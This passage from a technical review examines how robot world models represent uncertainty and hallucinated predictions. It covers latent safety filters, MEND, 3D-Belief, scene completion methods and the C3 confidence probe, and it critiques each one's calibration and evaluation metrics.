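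These results measure the agent's performance, so they don't establish that the discarded rollouts were the inaccurate ones. The threshold is also relative to the average uncertainty at each depth, because uncertainty normally rises with depth. A filter with one average for all depths did worse. But if nearly all rollouts become unreliable at the twelfth step, the average for that step rises too, and the filter keeps most of them.

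### Latent safety filters

Seo and colleagues use disagreement while the robot is acting. A latent safety filter checks each action that a policy or a human operator proposes. It relies on a classifier ℓ(z), which is negative in states that count as failures, and on a value V that looks ahead. Leaving out a discount factor,

V(z) = min(ℓ(z), max over actions of V(next z)).

V is negative if the robot will eventually fail whatever it does. The filter predicts the next state under the proposed action. If V at that state is above a small margin, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a backup policy takes over.

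All of this happens inside the world model, so the filter depends on what the model imagines, which can be wrong. In an example from Seo and colleagues, a simulated car had to avoid a rectangle that no car had entered in the training data. When the model imagined the car driving into it, the car jumped to a safe place in the next frame. The car cannot move that way, so this hallucination made a dangerous action look harmless. The imagined final state looked normal, so a check of that state alone would miss the problem.

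Their filter, UNISafe, therefore checks the transition from a state and action to the next state. Each network in an ensemble of five to ten predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next latent state. The uncertainty u is the disagreement term from the first section, computed with a form of entropy that is easier to calculate for Gaussians. If u exceeds a threshold ε, the filter treats the transition as a failure, just as it would a falling block.

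Seo and colleagues set ε with conformal prediction, a method that derives a threshold from held-out data. For each held-out trajectory, they find a value that nearly all of its steps stay below. They then choose ε so that most trajectories' values lie under it. With 99 trajectories and a tolerance of 5%, ε is the 95th smallest value. The value for a new trajectory of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding ε. This limits false alarms but not missed warnings, because the held-out data contain no unfamiliar transitions.

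The choice of threshold and signal mattered in the car simulation. In a version where the training data contained no failures, UNISafe recognised 95% of the unsafe states. Raising the threshold ε by 0.3 reduced this to 43%. The figure was 56% for a method based only on how unusual the predicted state looked.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while the top block stayed on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran 1,000 trials:

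| Filter | Success | Failure | Time ran out | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and disagreement (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and variance of the members' mean predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the filter for known failures, but it overrode more than a third of all actions, and the robot still failed in one trial out of five. The method in the last row, which uses a measure much like Liu and colleagues' u, prevented slightly more failures but left the robot unable to finish in over a quarter of the trials. UNISafe also lowered the failure rate when a real robot arm repeated 50 sequences of moves that had knocked over a Jenga tower.

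### When every member agrees and is wrong

Disagreement is a sign of missing training data, so it is little help in detecting an object that is hidden in a familiar way. Suppose a robot arm reaches past a shelf, and in 20% of the training data there was a hand behind it. All ensemble members learn the same 20% probability, so u stays low and UNISafe's threshold doesn't stop the arm. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for aleatoric uncertainty and uses the expected safety violation.

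As in the warehouse example, the members can also share a mistake. Suppose someone moves the ball and screen to a new room, where a hidden box always stops the ball. The members still make the same predictions they learned in the old room. Surprise reveals the mistake better, once the agent has looked a few times. It averaged 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50 nats in the old room, but is 1.61 every time in the new one. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that similarly compares the model's predictions with what the robot then observes. The filter builds a set of possible states from the errors and uses the lowest safety value in that set. Large errors make it more conservative about the next action, but it can respond only after the first few errors.

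The encoder can also cause all members to make the same mistake. They read the same latent state, so if the encoder gives a full cup and an empty cup the same state, adding members will not reveal the difference. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* notes that filters in general can distinguish only what the encoder keeps. In the experiments of *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), policies became unsafe when the latent state did not reveal the feature that determined safety.

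UNISafe's ensemble is also separate from the network that generates the imagined states, so its small networks can make similar predictions even when the main network is wrong. Seo and colleagues note that the ensemble may not reflect the model's true uncertainty, and that the model can still mispredict familiar kinds of transitions. The recurrent baseline in Yang and colleagues' drone study was overconfident too, as a later section describes.

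### MEND: finding the wrong part of a prediction

Surprise and disagreement each give one number for a whole state. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) try to find which part of a predicted state is wrong. They can do this because they use a different kind of latent model, DINO-WM, which preserves the spatial layout of an image. It represents the image as 196 tokens, each a list of 384 numbers describing one patch.

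They call a predicted state hallucinated if the action the agent took could not lead there in the real environment, and they divide such states into two types:

- **Type S, unreachable state:** no action could lead there. A wall dissolves, or an object appears from nowhere.
- **Type A, incorrect action outcome:** some action could lead there, but not the one the agent took. The agent moves left and the model predicts the result of moving right.

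The car that jumped out of the rectangle would be type S.

The errors were unevenly spread, especially in long rollouts. In predictions one step ahead, the most suspicious fifth of the tokens, about 39 of the 196, accounted for roughly a third of the total error. In long rollouts, where the model builds on its own predictions without new images, the same share accounted for over 80%.

MEND trains one additional network, on real transitions only. The training procedure takes the true next state, adds random noise to it, and teaches the network to point from the noisy version back towards states that can follow the present one. Given a prediction from the world model, the network outputs an arrow for every token, the score s. The method uses these arrows in three steps:

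1. **Detect.** The squared length of all arrows together measures how far the prediction is from a reachable state. MEND compares it with typical values for correct predictions.
2. **Localise.** The length of each token's arrow indicates how wrong that patch is.
3. **Correct.** The state moves a short way along the arrows, towards prediction + σ²s, where σ is the noise level. A further term pulls it back towards the original prediction.

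The tests used two simple navigation environments, Wall and PointMaze. Detection is measured by the chance that a wrong prediction scores higher than a correct one, and localisation by a precision score. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

| | Wall | PointMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, MEND | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Detection, one bell curve fitted to valid states | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Localisation, MEND | 0.71 | 0.87 |
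| Change in error after a one-step correction | −6.4% | −3.0% |
| Predictions that the correction improved | 98.5% | 99.5% |

In PointMaze, the method is better at locating errors than at detecting whether a prediction has one. But the detection figures are hard to interpret because Alrasheed and colleagues labelled the half of the predictions with the largest errors as wrong. A prediction labelled "wrong" may therefore contain nothing impossible.

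MEND's detector doesn't use the action, so it is designed to detect type S. A separate detector for type A, which was meant to infer the action from the predicted change, scored 0.49, no better than guessing. The world model received the action as an input, and even its wrong predictions usually fitted that action.

The corrections are reliable but small. In Wall, the average error grew from 1.77 at the first step of a rollout to 2.83 at the ninth. Correcting every step reduced these errors to 1.63 and 2.73, but correcting only the first step had no lasting effect. Alrasheed and colleagues did not test whether an agent acts better with corrected states.

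The gain is limited because the arrows lead back to the nearest reachable state, which may not be the one that occurs. In both test environments, an action taken in a given state has only one possible result, whereas behind the screen there are two. If the model predicts that the ball comes out when it is actually stuck, the prediction is still a reachable state, so MEND would not flag or change it.

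## 3D-Belief: a 3D scene that separates observed from imagined parts

Latent models like Dreamer don't record which parts of a scene were seen and which were inferred. *3D-Belief* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) returns to an explicit 3D scene and labels each element as observed or imagined. The model samples several complete scenes that fit what a robot has seen so far. When the next image arrives, it keeps the observed elements and samples the imagined ones again.

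### Keeping one set and redrawing the other

3D-Belief builds its scene from 3D Gaussians, soft-edged ellipsoids that together form the surfaces of a room. Each has a position, a shape, an opacity, a colour and a list of numbers describing what it belongs to. This list approximates the output of CLIP, a model that converts images and texts into comparable lists, so a robot can search the scene for "red mug" without a fixed catalogue of objects. A program shows the scene from a given camera position by projecting the ellipsoids onto the image and blending them, which is fast enough for a planner to inspect many imagined views.

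At each step the model draws a new scene from

p(new scene | new image, observed Gaussians so far).

The model adds newly seen surfaces to the observed set, discards the old imagined Gaussians and samples new ones. Yin and colleagues replace the imagined Gaussians because the earlier guesses may conflict with the new evidence.

Suppose a robot sees the foot of a bed through a door. In one sampled scene, the bed has a tall headboard with a window beyond it, and in another it has a low headboard and there is a wardrobe in the room. The robot steps forward and sees a low headboard. Both samples now contain that headboard as an observed object, and the model redraws everything still out of sight. It therefore never uses an imagined wardrobe as evidence for anything else. However, the wardrobe can vanish from one step to the next even when the new image contains no information about that part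 of the room, which is a problem if the robot was heading there.

Several such samples together represent the belief. Each sample is a whole scene, so it preserves dependencies between places, as the sampled floor plans described earlier do.

The labels apply only to surfaces, since empty air has no Gaussians. A gap among the observed Gaussians can therefore be either free space or space that no camera has covered. OctoMap avoids this ambiguity by storing free cells. With 3D-Belief, a planner has to work out which earlier lines of sight crossed the gap to tell the two apart.

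### Training on pairs of images

Each training example consists of two frames from the same video, called context and target, with their camera positions. Training does not require complete scans of buildings.

1. The training program adds random noise to the target image.
2. The network receives the clean context image, the noisy target and both camera positions, and predicts one set of Gaussians for the whole scene.
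3. A renderer draws this scene from both cameras.
4. The loss compares the drawings with the two real images, in colour and in CLIP features, and also in depth where the dataset has it.

In use there is no target image, so the model starts with pure noise. It predicts a scene, renders it from the target camera, adds a smaller amount of noise and repeats until the noise is gone. This scheme comes from DFM, the diffusion model described two sections ago that predicted hidden chairs and sinks. 3D-Belief is far faster than DFM, taking about two seconds for a whole navigation step, although the two were tested on different tasks and hardware.

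The two frames are at most 10 frames apart in simulated houses and 100 in RealEstate10K, a collection of house-tour videos, so they usually show overlapping parts of one room. The network therefore gets a lot of training in extending a visible bed or wall, and probably much less in predicting what is in the next room.

### Completing rooms and objects

To test the imagined parts, Yin and colleagues built a benchmark called 3D-CORE from simulated houses. Its baseline, DFoT-VGGT, chains two existing models. The first generates a video of the unseen area, and the second reconstructs a 3D scene from that video. In the room completion task, with 263 cases, each method receives one image and predicts the rest of the room:

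| Measure | 3D-Belief | DFoT-VGGT |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy accuracy | 0.900 | 0.252 |
| IoU of free cells | 0.648 | 0.104 |
| IoU of occupied cells | 0.235 | 0.115 |
| Object precision | 0.678 | 0.639 |
| Object recall | 0.490 | 0.516 |
| Object F1 | 0.536 | 0.531 |

The gap in occupancy accuracy is very large, but the score of 0.900 overstates how well the model predicts the map. The measure counts only cells that both the true and the predicted map mark as free or occupied, so it doesn't penalize the model for cells it leaves blank. Its definition also doesn't exclude cells visible in the input image. And if nine tenths of the counted cells are free, a predicted map with no obstacles would also score 0.9. The IoU of 0.235 for occupied cells better indicates how well the model places walls and furniture.

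The two methods have about the same F1 score for objects. To compute it, a vision-language model lists the objects in the imagined views. F1 then combines precision, the share of listed objects that are really there, with recall, the share of real objects that are listed. The explicit 3D scene evidently helps predict where surfaces are, but hardly helps predict which objects the room contains.

A low F1 is not necessarily a fault, though. If half of all rooms that fit a certain view contain a plant, a perfectly calibrated model draws a plant in half of its samples, whether or not this room has one. Half of the plants it draws are then real, and it finds half of the real plants, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. A model that draws the plant every time has a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The overconfident model scores higher, so F1 can't show whether the samples have the right frequencies.

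How well 3D-Belief completes a single object depends heavily on how much of it is visible. With 55% of the object visible, a vision-language model recognised it in 93.0% of 3D-Belief's completions and 76.7% of the baseline's. With only 5% visible, the rates fell to 16.5% and 12.6%.

In the object permanence task, the camera moves away and comes back, and the researchers compare the first and last rendered images. 3D-Belief scored 0.123 on LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference between images, and the baseline scored 0.555. One would expect this result from a model that never discards its observed set. It is evidence about the model's memory, with little bearing on the imagined parts.

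Yin and colleagues also measure image quality differently for observed and imagined areas. For observed areas, they compare each rendered view with the real one. For imagined areas, they compare the generated views as a group with a collection of real views, because an unseen area can be filled in many plausible ways. A model could therefore score well on imagined areas with realistic views that don't match the actual rooms.

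### Searching with three guesses

In the search task, a simulated robot starts at a random place in an unfamiliar house and must find an object of a given type. If the object has already appeared in an observed image, the robot heads for it. Otherwise, the planner picks a few destinations in unobserved areas, plans a path to each and renders what the robot would see along the way in three sampled scenes. It scores each path by how likely these views are to contain the object. The robot follows the start of the best path, then the process repeats.

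| Method | Success | Weighted by path length | Weighted by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Belief | 59.17% | 39.07% | 40.24% |
| Gemini 3.0 choosing the actions | 45.00% | 37.81% | 41.47% |
| SPOC, a trained navigation policy | 31.67% | 30.97% | 30.56% |
| Observed geometry only, with frontier exploration | 27.50% | 25.82% | 22.66% |
| Observed geometry only, with Gemini 3.0 | 25.00% | 24.10% | 22.66% |
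| DFoT-VGGT, with Gemini 3.0 | 26.05% | 24.59% | 23.43% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the map includes imagined areas, and their success rates are almost the same. So adding imagined areas doesn't help by itself, and the quality of the 3D scene appears to matter.

3D-Belief found more objects than the Gemini agent, but its successful searches took less efficient paths. Their average path efficiency, calculated by dividing the path-weighted score by the success rate, was about 66% for 3D-Belief and 84% for Gemini. Some of that difference may come from harder targets that only 3D-Belief reached. The paper claims the best results throughout, but Gemini's time-weighted score is slightly higher.

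In an ablation, the robot succeeded in 35.14% of searches with a single sampled scene and 45.83% with the full method, which supports using several samples. But 45.83% is well below the main reported result of 59.17% and about the same as Gemini's 45.00%, so the size of the lead over Gemini is uncertain.

On a real robot in a furnished mock apartment, a version of 3D-Belief trained on RealEstate10K succeeded in 55.56% of trials, compared with 23.08% for the Gemini agent. The test was probably small, since these percentages match five successes in nine trials and three in thirteen, or small multiples of those counts. The result is encouraging evidence that the method transfers from videos to a robot, but the test covered little variety, with five target objects and three starting positions in one apartment.

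Three samples can suggest places to look, but they are far too few to estimate a probability. If the model puts a mug on a hidden shelf in 20% of the scenes it generates, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that none of three samples will include it.

*3D-Belief* does not test whether the spread of the samples is calibrated, either in its main experiments or in its appendix, so it is also unknown whether the 20% would be right. The appendix gives confidence intervals, but they describe variation between search episodes, not between sampled scenes. Yin and colleagues warn that a robot could behave unsafely if it treated plausible but incorrect completions as facts. For any practical use, they ask for collision checks and a clear separation of observed and imagined content.

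### What the label "observed" covers

3D-Belief assumes a static world. Its observed set only grows, so if somebody carries a chair out of the room, the chair stays in the scene, labeled as observed. The label records that a camera covered the surface, but not when. An occupancy grid would remove the chair after a few beams had passed through the place where it stood.

The observed parts of the scene also involve a smaller inference. The model receives colour images without depth, so it has to estimate how far away each visible surface is. An observed Gaussian therefore has a colour that the camera measured and a position that a network predicted. On the real robot, a depth camera corrects only the overall scale.

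*SCENEANYTHING* (Xue, Hadadan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of content for this reason. In the paper's example, the visible front of a building is observed, its distance is estimated and its unseen back wall is inferred. The system turns a video into an editable scene of separate objects. Vision models estimate depth and outline the objects, and language-model agents then write programs that build each one, including the sides the video never shows. The agents record those sides as inferred.

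One of the videos, filmed from a boat, shows the river fronts of the buildings on the Palace Embankment in Saint Petersburg, but not their courtyards, their roofs or the city behind them. One version of the finished scene uses the record to colour objects blue if they were measured from the footage and orange if they have inferred parts or detail. Almost everything is orange when viewed from the land side. Each object has a single colour, so this picture is coarser than 3D-Belief's labels, which can mark half of a bed as seen and the other half as unseen.

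The record also covers things that are in view but too small to make out. If the windows of a distant house are blurred, the program generates windows from an estimated size and spacing and marks them as inferred. When a virtual camera moves closer than the real one did, the program adds another layer of detail and marks that as inferred too. This is useful because the program may have to guess most of the detail even in parts of the environment that are in full view of a sensor.

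The system lacks a usable measure of uncertainty. It builds one completion of each hidden part, so the label "inferred" covers both a roof that is almost certainly there and a courtyard that could have any layout. Xue and colleagues instruct the agents to give a confidence for each inferred part, but do not check these confidences in their evaluation. For new camera positions, they measure how similar each view is to the best-matching frame of the video. Their scenes score 0.53 on average, and the best of three rival methods scores 0.38. A hidden side scores well on this measure if it resembles the visible side, whether or not it matches the real building.

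### Keeping unseen space out of the training data

Whether a region was observed can also matter in the training data. Real 3D scans have holes under tables and behind furniture, and a network trained on them may learn to treat the holes as part of the world. Ramakrishnan and colleagues faced a similar problem with the void outside scanned buildings.

*Seen2Scene* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) marks unobserved space with a special value. It stores each scan as a grid of voxels 1.1 cm wide, each holding the distance to the nearest surface, cut off at three voxel widths. The value lies between −3.3 and +3.3 cm near a surface and is +3.3 cm in observed free space. Voxels that the scanner did not observe get exactly −3.3 cm.

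Training has two stages. The first network learns to compress a scan into a compact code and reconstruct the scan from it, and the second learns to generate such codes from noise. Both losses leave out the unseen voxels, so training doesn't penalize anything the model puts there. To teach the model to fill in missing geometry, Meng and colleagues remove some of a scan's depth images and train it to produce the geometry of the full scan. A table half hidden in one scan is visible from the other side in another, and over thousands of rooms the model learns what whole tables look like.

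Without the masks, the model treated the unseen space under a table as empty and generated scenes with holes there. Masking reduced a measure of the distance between generated and real scenes from 20.28 to 14.56. An automatic quality rating rose only slightly, from 5.66 to 5.70 out of 10.

Masking can't supply information about places that no scanner reaches, such as the inside of closed cupboards. The training loss doesn't cover these places, so what the model generates there depends on how it generalises from elsewhere.

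The finished scene no longer separates observed parts from completed ones, although training depended on that distinction. The decoder labels each voxel either "surface" or "empty", and Meng and colleagues describe no marking of the completed parts. A user could recover the distinction by checking which voxels held the special value in the input scan. In 3D-Belief, by contrast, the labels are present while the robot is acting, but the training loss does not use them.

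*ORCA* (Jakubowska, Zięba and Spurek, 2026) builds a 3D scene from one photograph and fills the gaps that appear when the camera moves. Thin gaps next to objects get colours and depths from the surrounding background. Only large, compact gaps go to an image generator, which is used at most twice per scene. New Gaussians never change the existing ones, so a guess made for one view is fixed for all later views. That makes sense for a single photograph, where no further observation can contradict the guess, but in a robot it would prevent the correction that 3D-Belief makes at every step.

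### What agreement between samples means

None of these labels indicates how likely a guess is to be right. The obvious way to find out is to sample several times and see where the results differ, as Vuong, Ramanan and Narasimhan (2026) tried in *FixAnything*.

Vuong and colleagues' model repairs videos rendered from poor 3D reconstructions. It receives the damaged video and a mask marking which frames are already clean, which serves as a simple provenance label for whole frames. Without the mask, the model painted over correct content. In one example, a wet-floor sign disappeared from a clean frame, and nearby frames lost content too. Vuong and colleagues call all invented content hallucination and consider it a failure only if it contradicts the observations, so most of what they call hallucination is what this report calls completion.

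They ran the model five times with different random seeds and used the standard deviation at each pixel as its uncertainty. Sky and ground varied little between runs, while buildings varied a lot. They then compared the results with the real images. Image quality (PSNR) was 25.7 dB on the quarter of pixels that varied least and 14.4 dB on the quarter that varied most, equivalent to typical errors of about 5% and 19% of the brightness range.

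The variation across the five seeds helps rank pixels by accuracy and requires no extra training. Vuong and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, and part of the difference in accuracy may arise because some pixels are easy to predict. Sky is smooth and easy to get right, and pixels that the input video already shows clearly should both vary less and be more accurate. A comparison with a simpler guide, such as the distance to the nearest clean frame, would show how much the five seeds add.

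Ranking is also a weaker property than calibration. Let x be a sampled value and t the true one, and suppose that, given the observations, the model's random draw is independent of what is really there. The expected squared error is then

E(x − t)² = Var(x) + Var(t) + (mean of x − mean of t)².

Only the first term can be calculated from the samples. If the model's distribution is correct, x and t have the same mean and variance, and the expected error is exactly twice the variance between samples. This can be checked for any model that can produce several samples for scenes where the truth is available. Passing the check doesn't prove calibration, but a model whose error is far more than twice its variance is overconfident. Vuong and colleagues report the errors of the two groups without their average variance, so their figures don't show whether their model passes.

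In the half-open door example, x = 1 if a sample contains a table and t = 1 if the room does. The model draws a table in 80% of its samples, so the variance is 0.16. In the homes, the expected error is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0 = 0.32, twice the variance, as it should be. In the warehouses, where 10% of the rooms have a table, the expected error rises to 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.74, although the samples agree with one another just as much. Their agreement reflects the probability the model assigns to a table, which it learned from homes.

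Variation between seeds could still rise in places that the training data barely covers, which a later section examines.

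## C3: a video model that rates its own output region by region

C3 needs to generate a video only once to estimate which parts of it are doubtful, whereas Vuong and colleagues had to generate five versions to find the doubtful pixels. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced C3 in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*. They developed it for generators that predict what a robot's camera will record if the robot carries out a given series of actions. Alongside the video, C3 outputs a confidence estimate for every small region of every frame.

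### Why a guess looks as sharp as an observation

Suppose a robot arm hides part of a kitchen worktop. When the arm moves away in the generated video, the model has to fill in the uncovered area, which could be bare or hold a spoon. A network trained to predict one image by minimising squared error would average the two possibilities into a faint, transparent spoon, and the blur would at least hint at the uncertainty. A diffusion model generates a sample instead, so the frame shows either a complete spoon or none. The decoder renders this guess exactly as it renders the parts of the scene that the camera saw. A video frame has no pixel value for "not seen", unlike an occupancy grid, which can leave a cell without a reading.

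A user could generate many videos and count the spoons, but this works only if the generator produces each outcome as often as it occurs in reality. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent video models on nine scenes with known probabilities, such as the throw of a die or a ball rolling down a symmetrical fork, generating 32 videos per scene from the same starting image. Most combinations of model and scene deviated significantly from the true distribution, usually because the model produced a few outcomes far too often. At the extreme, Google's Veo 3.1 produced only one face of the die, so a user counting its outcomes would wrongly conclude that the result was certain.

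### From latent video to heat map

C3 adds a second network, called a probe, which learns from the generator's errors. Training works as follows:

1. An encoder compresses a real robot video into a latent video, a grid of patches that each hold several numbers.
2. The training program adds noise to the latent video. The generator receives the noisy version and the robot's actions, and predicts how to remove the noise.
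3. The probe reads the features in the generator's second-to-last layer, together with the actions and the noise level. It outputs a confidence q between 0 and 1 for each number in each patch.
4. The program compares the generator's prediction x̂ with the real value x* and computes a label:

   y = 1 if |x̂ − x*| < ε, otherwise y = 0.

5. The Brier score or cross-entropy (the log loss) penalises the probe for the difference between q and y.

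Both losses are strictly proper, so the probe minimizes either one in expectation by reporting the true probability that the error is below the threshold ε. Switching between them changed the calibration error by only about 0.0003. The probe's loss does not alter the generator, and video quality stayed about the same as without the probe.

Mei and colleagues prove that the confidence is calibrated if training finds the best possible probe. However, even that probe can't distinguish between two kinds of patch if their features look the same, so it can only give both the same confidence, averaged across the two.

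The confidences apply to latent values, so they must be decoded before a person can view them. Mei and colleagues encode solid red, green and blue frames into the latent space, mix the three codes according to the confidence in each patch, and run the ordinary video decoder on the result. On the project page for *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, blue marks regions that are confidently accurate, green marks those that are confidently inaccurate, and red marks those in between. A patch with a confidence near zero is therefore green, so a user who checks only the red areas will miss the worst-rated regions.

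### One patch by hand

In an invented example, a single latent number represents the spot behind the arm. It is 0 for bare worktop and 0.8 for a spoon. Once the arm has gone, 70% of similar training videos show bare worktop and 30% show a spoon.

Suppose the generator draws bare worktop and the error threshold is 0.5. In 70% of cases the real spot is bare, so the error is 0 and the label is 1. In the other 30% there is a spoon, so the error is 0.8 and the label is 0. Training therefore moves the confidence towards 0.7. When the generator draws the spoon instead, the correct confidence is 0.3. The probe can output a different confidence in each case because the generator's features reflect what it is drawing.

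With a threshold of 0.9, the wrong guess also counts as accurate, and the correct confidence rises to 1. Nothing about the worktop has become clearer. A C3 confidence is meaningful only together with its threshold, and the three versions of the method differ in how they handle it:

| Version | What the confidence refers to | Loss | Correlation with error on Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-scale | One threshold, chosen before training | Brier | −0.373 |
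| Multi-class | The range that the error falls in | Cross-entropy | Positive; −0.130 for ranges up to 0.2 |
| Continuous-scale | Any threshold the user supplies | Brier or cross-entropy | −0.172 |

For the bare worktop, the multi-class version should assign a probability of 0.7 to the lowest error range and 0.3 to the range that contains 0.8. The continuous-scale version takes the threshold as an extra input and trains on 28 threshold values between 0.1 and 1.

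Mei and colleagues compute C3's label from the error of a single denoising step, because generating a finished video takes many steps and would be too slow to repeat throughout training. When the input is almost pure noise, a single step yields roughly the average of the possible outcomes, here 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. That is off by 0.24 if the spot is bare and by 0.56 if there is a spoon. At a threshold of 0.6 both count as accurate, so the probe learns a confidence of 1. But a finished video shows either worktop or spoon, and even if the generator draws them in the right proportions, it is off by 0.8 in 42% of cases (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7).

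This may explain a result in *ConfAL-WM* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which attached a similar probe to a different robot video model and also trained it on single-step errors. When the probe's confidence was compared with the errors in fully generated videos, it was noticeably overconfident near the paper's main threshold. The calibration error fell as the threshold was loosened, although the confidence maps stayed the same. C3, by contrast, was underconfident in its own tests at thresholds of 0.3 or less.

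### Good calibration, weak correlation

Mei and colleagues trained C3 on two collections of robot videos. Bridge uses a WidowX robot arm. DROID uses a Panda arm and several cameras, and covers a much wider range of tasks and places. The tests used 110 trajectories (recorded robot movements) from Bridge and 83 from DROID. On DROID, the continuous-scale version had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.073, and the gap between confidence and accuracy in its worst confidence group was 0.174. All three versions had low calibration errors on Bridge, and the fixed-scale version did best.

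The correlations between confidence and error are less impressive. They should be clearly negative, because a useful confidence is low where the error is high. On Bridge, the correlation was −0.373 for the fixed-scale version but only −0.172 for the continuous-scale version. On DROID, it was −0.149 for the continuous-scale version. All three are statistically significant at the 99% level, but a test on this many patches can detect even a very weak relationship.

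In the multi-class version, confidence and error were positively correlated at first, meaning the model tended to be more confident where the video was worse. Mei and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training examples with large errors. The correlation fell to −0.130 after they restricted the analysis to error ranges up to 0.2. Their explanation is reasonable, but they chose the restriction after seeing the problem, and it removes the large errors that a user would most want to find.

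Low calibration error and weak correlation can easily go together. Imagine 1,000 patches, of which 900 show still background and are accurate 98% of the time. The other 100 are near the gripper and are accurate 70% of the time. Overall, 95.2% of the patches are accurate. Compare two probes:

| | Constant probe | Informed probe |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the background | 0.952 | 0.98 |
| Confidence near the gripper | 0.952 | 0.70 |
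| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| Correlation with being wrong | None | −0.39 |

As in the example of the dining rooms and studies, both probes have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. The constant probe would therefore score better than C3, whose ECE is 0.073, even though its heat map would be a single colour and couldn't distinguish reliable regions from unreliable ones. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that a map is useful.

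The correlation of −0.373 may be better than it looks, because even the informed probe, which gives the correct probability for every patch, reaches only −0.39. Its correlation is no stronger because 70 of the 100 patches near the gripper are accurate despite their lower confidence. Nobody has measured how predictable the generator's errors are, so how close C3 comes to the best achievable correlation is unknown. The other two versions, at −0.172 and −0.130, may be closer to the constant probe.

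Mei and colleagues compared C3 with a simpler method, which generates several videos from the same input and uses the variance between them as a measure of uncertainty. This variance had a correlation of 0.42 with the error, slightly stronger than the −0.36 for C3's confidence scores. C3's correlation is negative because higher confidence should go with lower error. C3's advantage is that it needs only one video.

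All these errors are differences between latent values, so it matters whether they reflect visible mistakes. Mei and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between latent error and the perceptual measure LPIPS. But their table also lists +0.83 for PSNR, a quality score that should fall as errors grow. They say they expect a negative correlation with PSNR, so the plus sign is probably a misprint.

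Calibration also depends on how the generator works. With diffusion forcing, which allows different noise levels within one video, the ECE rose to about 0.33 and the confidences became far too low. Mei and colleagues suspect the cause is the repeated use of earlier predictions, but leave the question open.

Liu and colleagues' tests on the other video model provide the most direct evidence of how well such a map locates errors. Risk, defined as one minus the confidence, had a rank correlation with error of 0.540 for single patches and 0.590 for whole frames. The 5% of patches with the highest risk included only about 22% of the 5% with the largest errors. That is over four times as many as chance would give, but it misses most of the worst patches. Liu and colleagues therefore use the map as a gradual weight rather than to cut out regions.

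### The area behind the arm

Mei and colleagues support the claim that C3 responds to occlusion with a single example and do not measure the effect over a test set. In the example, a robot arm hides part of the scene while it grasps a red spoon, and the heat map marks the areas behind the arm as uncertain as the task proceeds. Liu and colleagues also rely on selected examples to show that temporarily hidden objects appear in high-risk regions.

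A proper test would mark the patches that the arm hides or has just uncovered and compute the expected calibration error (ECE) for those alone, because large errors in a few patches barely change the overall ECE. If 20 of 1,000 patches were hidden and the confidence in each was wrong by 0.5, they would add only 0.01 to it. The test would also have to separate the effect of occlusion from that of movement. Predictions near a moving arm tend to be uncertain anyway, so a red area behind the arm may have little to do with occlusion.

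The map also rates pixels rather than places. While the arm is in front of the worktop, the confidence of those pixels refers to the arm, and the worktop behind it has no rating until the generated arm moves away. The inside of a closed cupboard gets a rating only if the robot opens the door in the video. C3's ratings don't show whether the camera ever saw a place, so a still worktop that the generator invented can have a higher confidence than a moving gripper in full view.

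A low rating can also have several causes, because the label compares the generated video with the one video that the robot recorded. In the worktop example, the rating is 0.7 because nothing in view shows whether there is a spoon. A poorly trained generator could also get 0.7 on a spot that a better one would predict perfectly. The rating is the same in both cases, although the first uncertainty is aleatoric and the second is epistemic. The project page for *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* lists both kinds among what C3 detects, from deforming objects to the effects of mass and friction, which a camera cannot observe.

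For the same reason, C3's label doesn't distinguish a hallucination from a reasonable but wrong guess. In one Bridge video, the robot tries to pick up a pot and a green object appears in its gripper from nowhere, then changes shape and colour. The heat map marks the object in red. If the model drew a spoon behind the arm, the spoon could get the same rating, even though it is plausible and consistent with everything the camera has recorded.

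Liu and colleagues' main experiment suggests that at least part of the model's uncertainty comes from a lack of training data. They selected training videos from 50 simulated robot tasks, taking more from tasks with a higher average risk. Retraining on these videos gave the model a reconstruction score of 0.722, compared with 0.641 for a random selection of the same size. If the risk had reflected only things that no model could predict, the extra videos should not have helped. But most of this gain didn't require a confidence map. Selecting videos with GVL, which uses a vision-language model to score a robot's progress, gave a score of 0.709.

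### Changed kitchens and forgotten doubts

To test C3 outside its training data, Mei and colleagues recorded 50 trajectories with a real WidowX arm in a toy kitchen. They changed five things, with ten trajectories for each:

- the background, for example by adding a skeleton
- the colour of the lighting
- the amount of clutter
- the object the robot had to grasp, or its position
- the appearance of the gripper, for example by attaching a towel or a soft toy

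The generated videos became visibly worse, but the ECE over all 50 was 0.0998, and the largest gap in any confidence group was 0.171. In the example heat maps, uncertainty rises as the arm approaches the skeleton. Under extreme lighting, the generator changed the scene's colours, apparently towards those in its training data, and C3 marked the recoloured regions as uncertain.

These results are encouraging, since C3 could easily have remained confident while the videos got worse. But the robot and the kind of setting stayed the same, and every change was visible to the camera, so the test doesn't cover a kitchen that looks ordinary but has unusual things hidden from view. It also doesn't measure how often C3 correctly detects an unfamiliar scene, although Mei and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of such detection.

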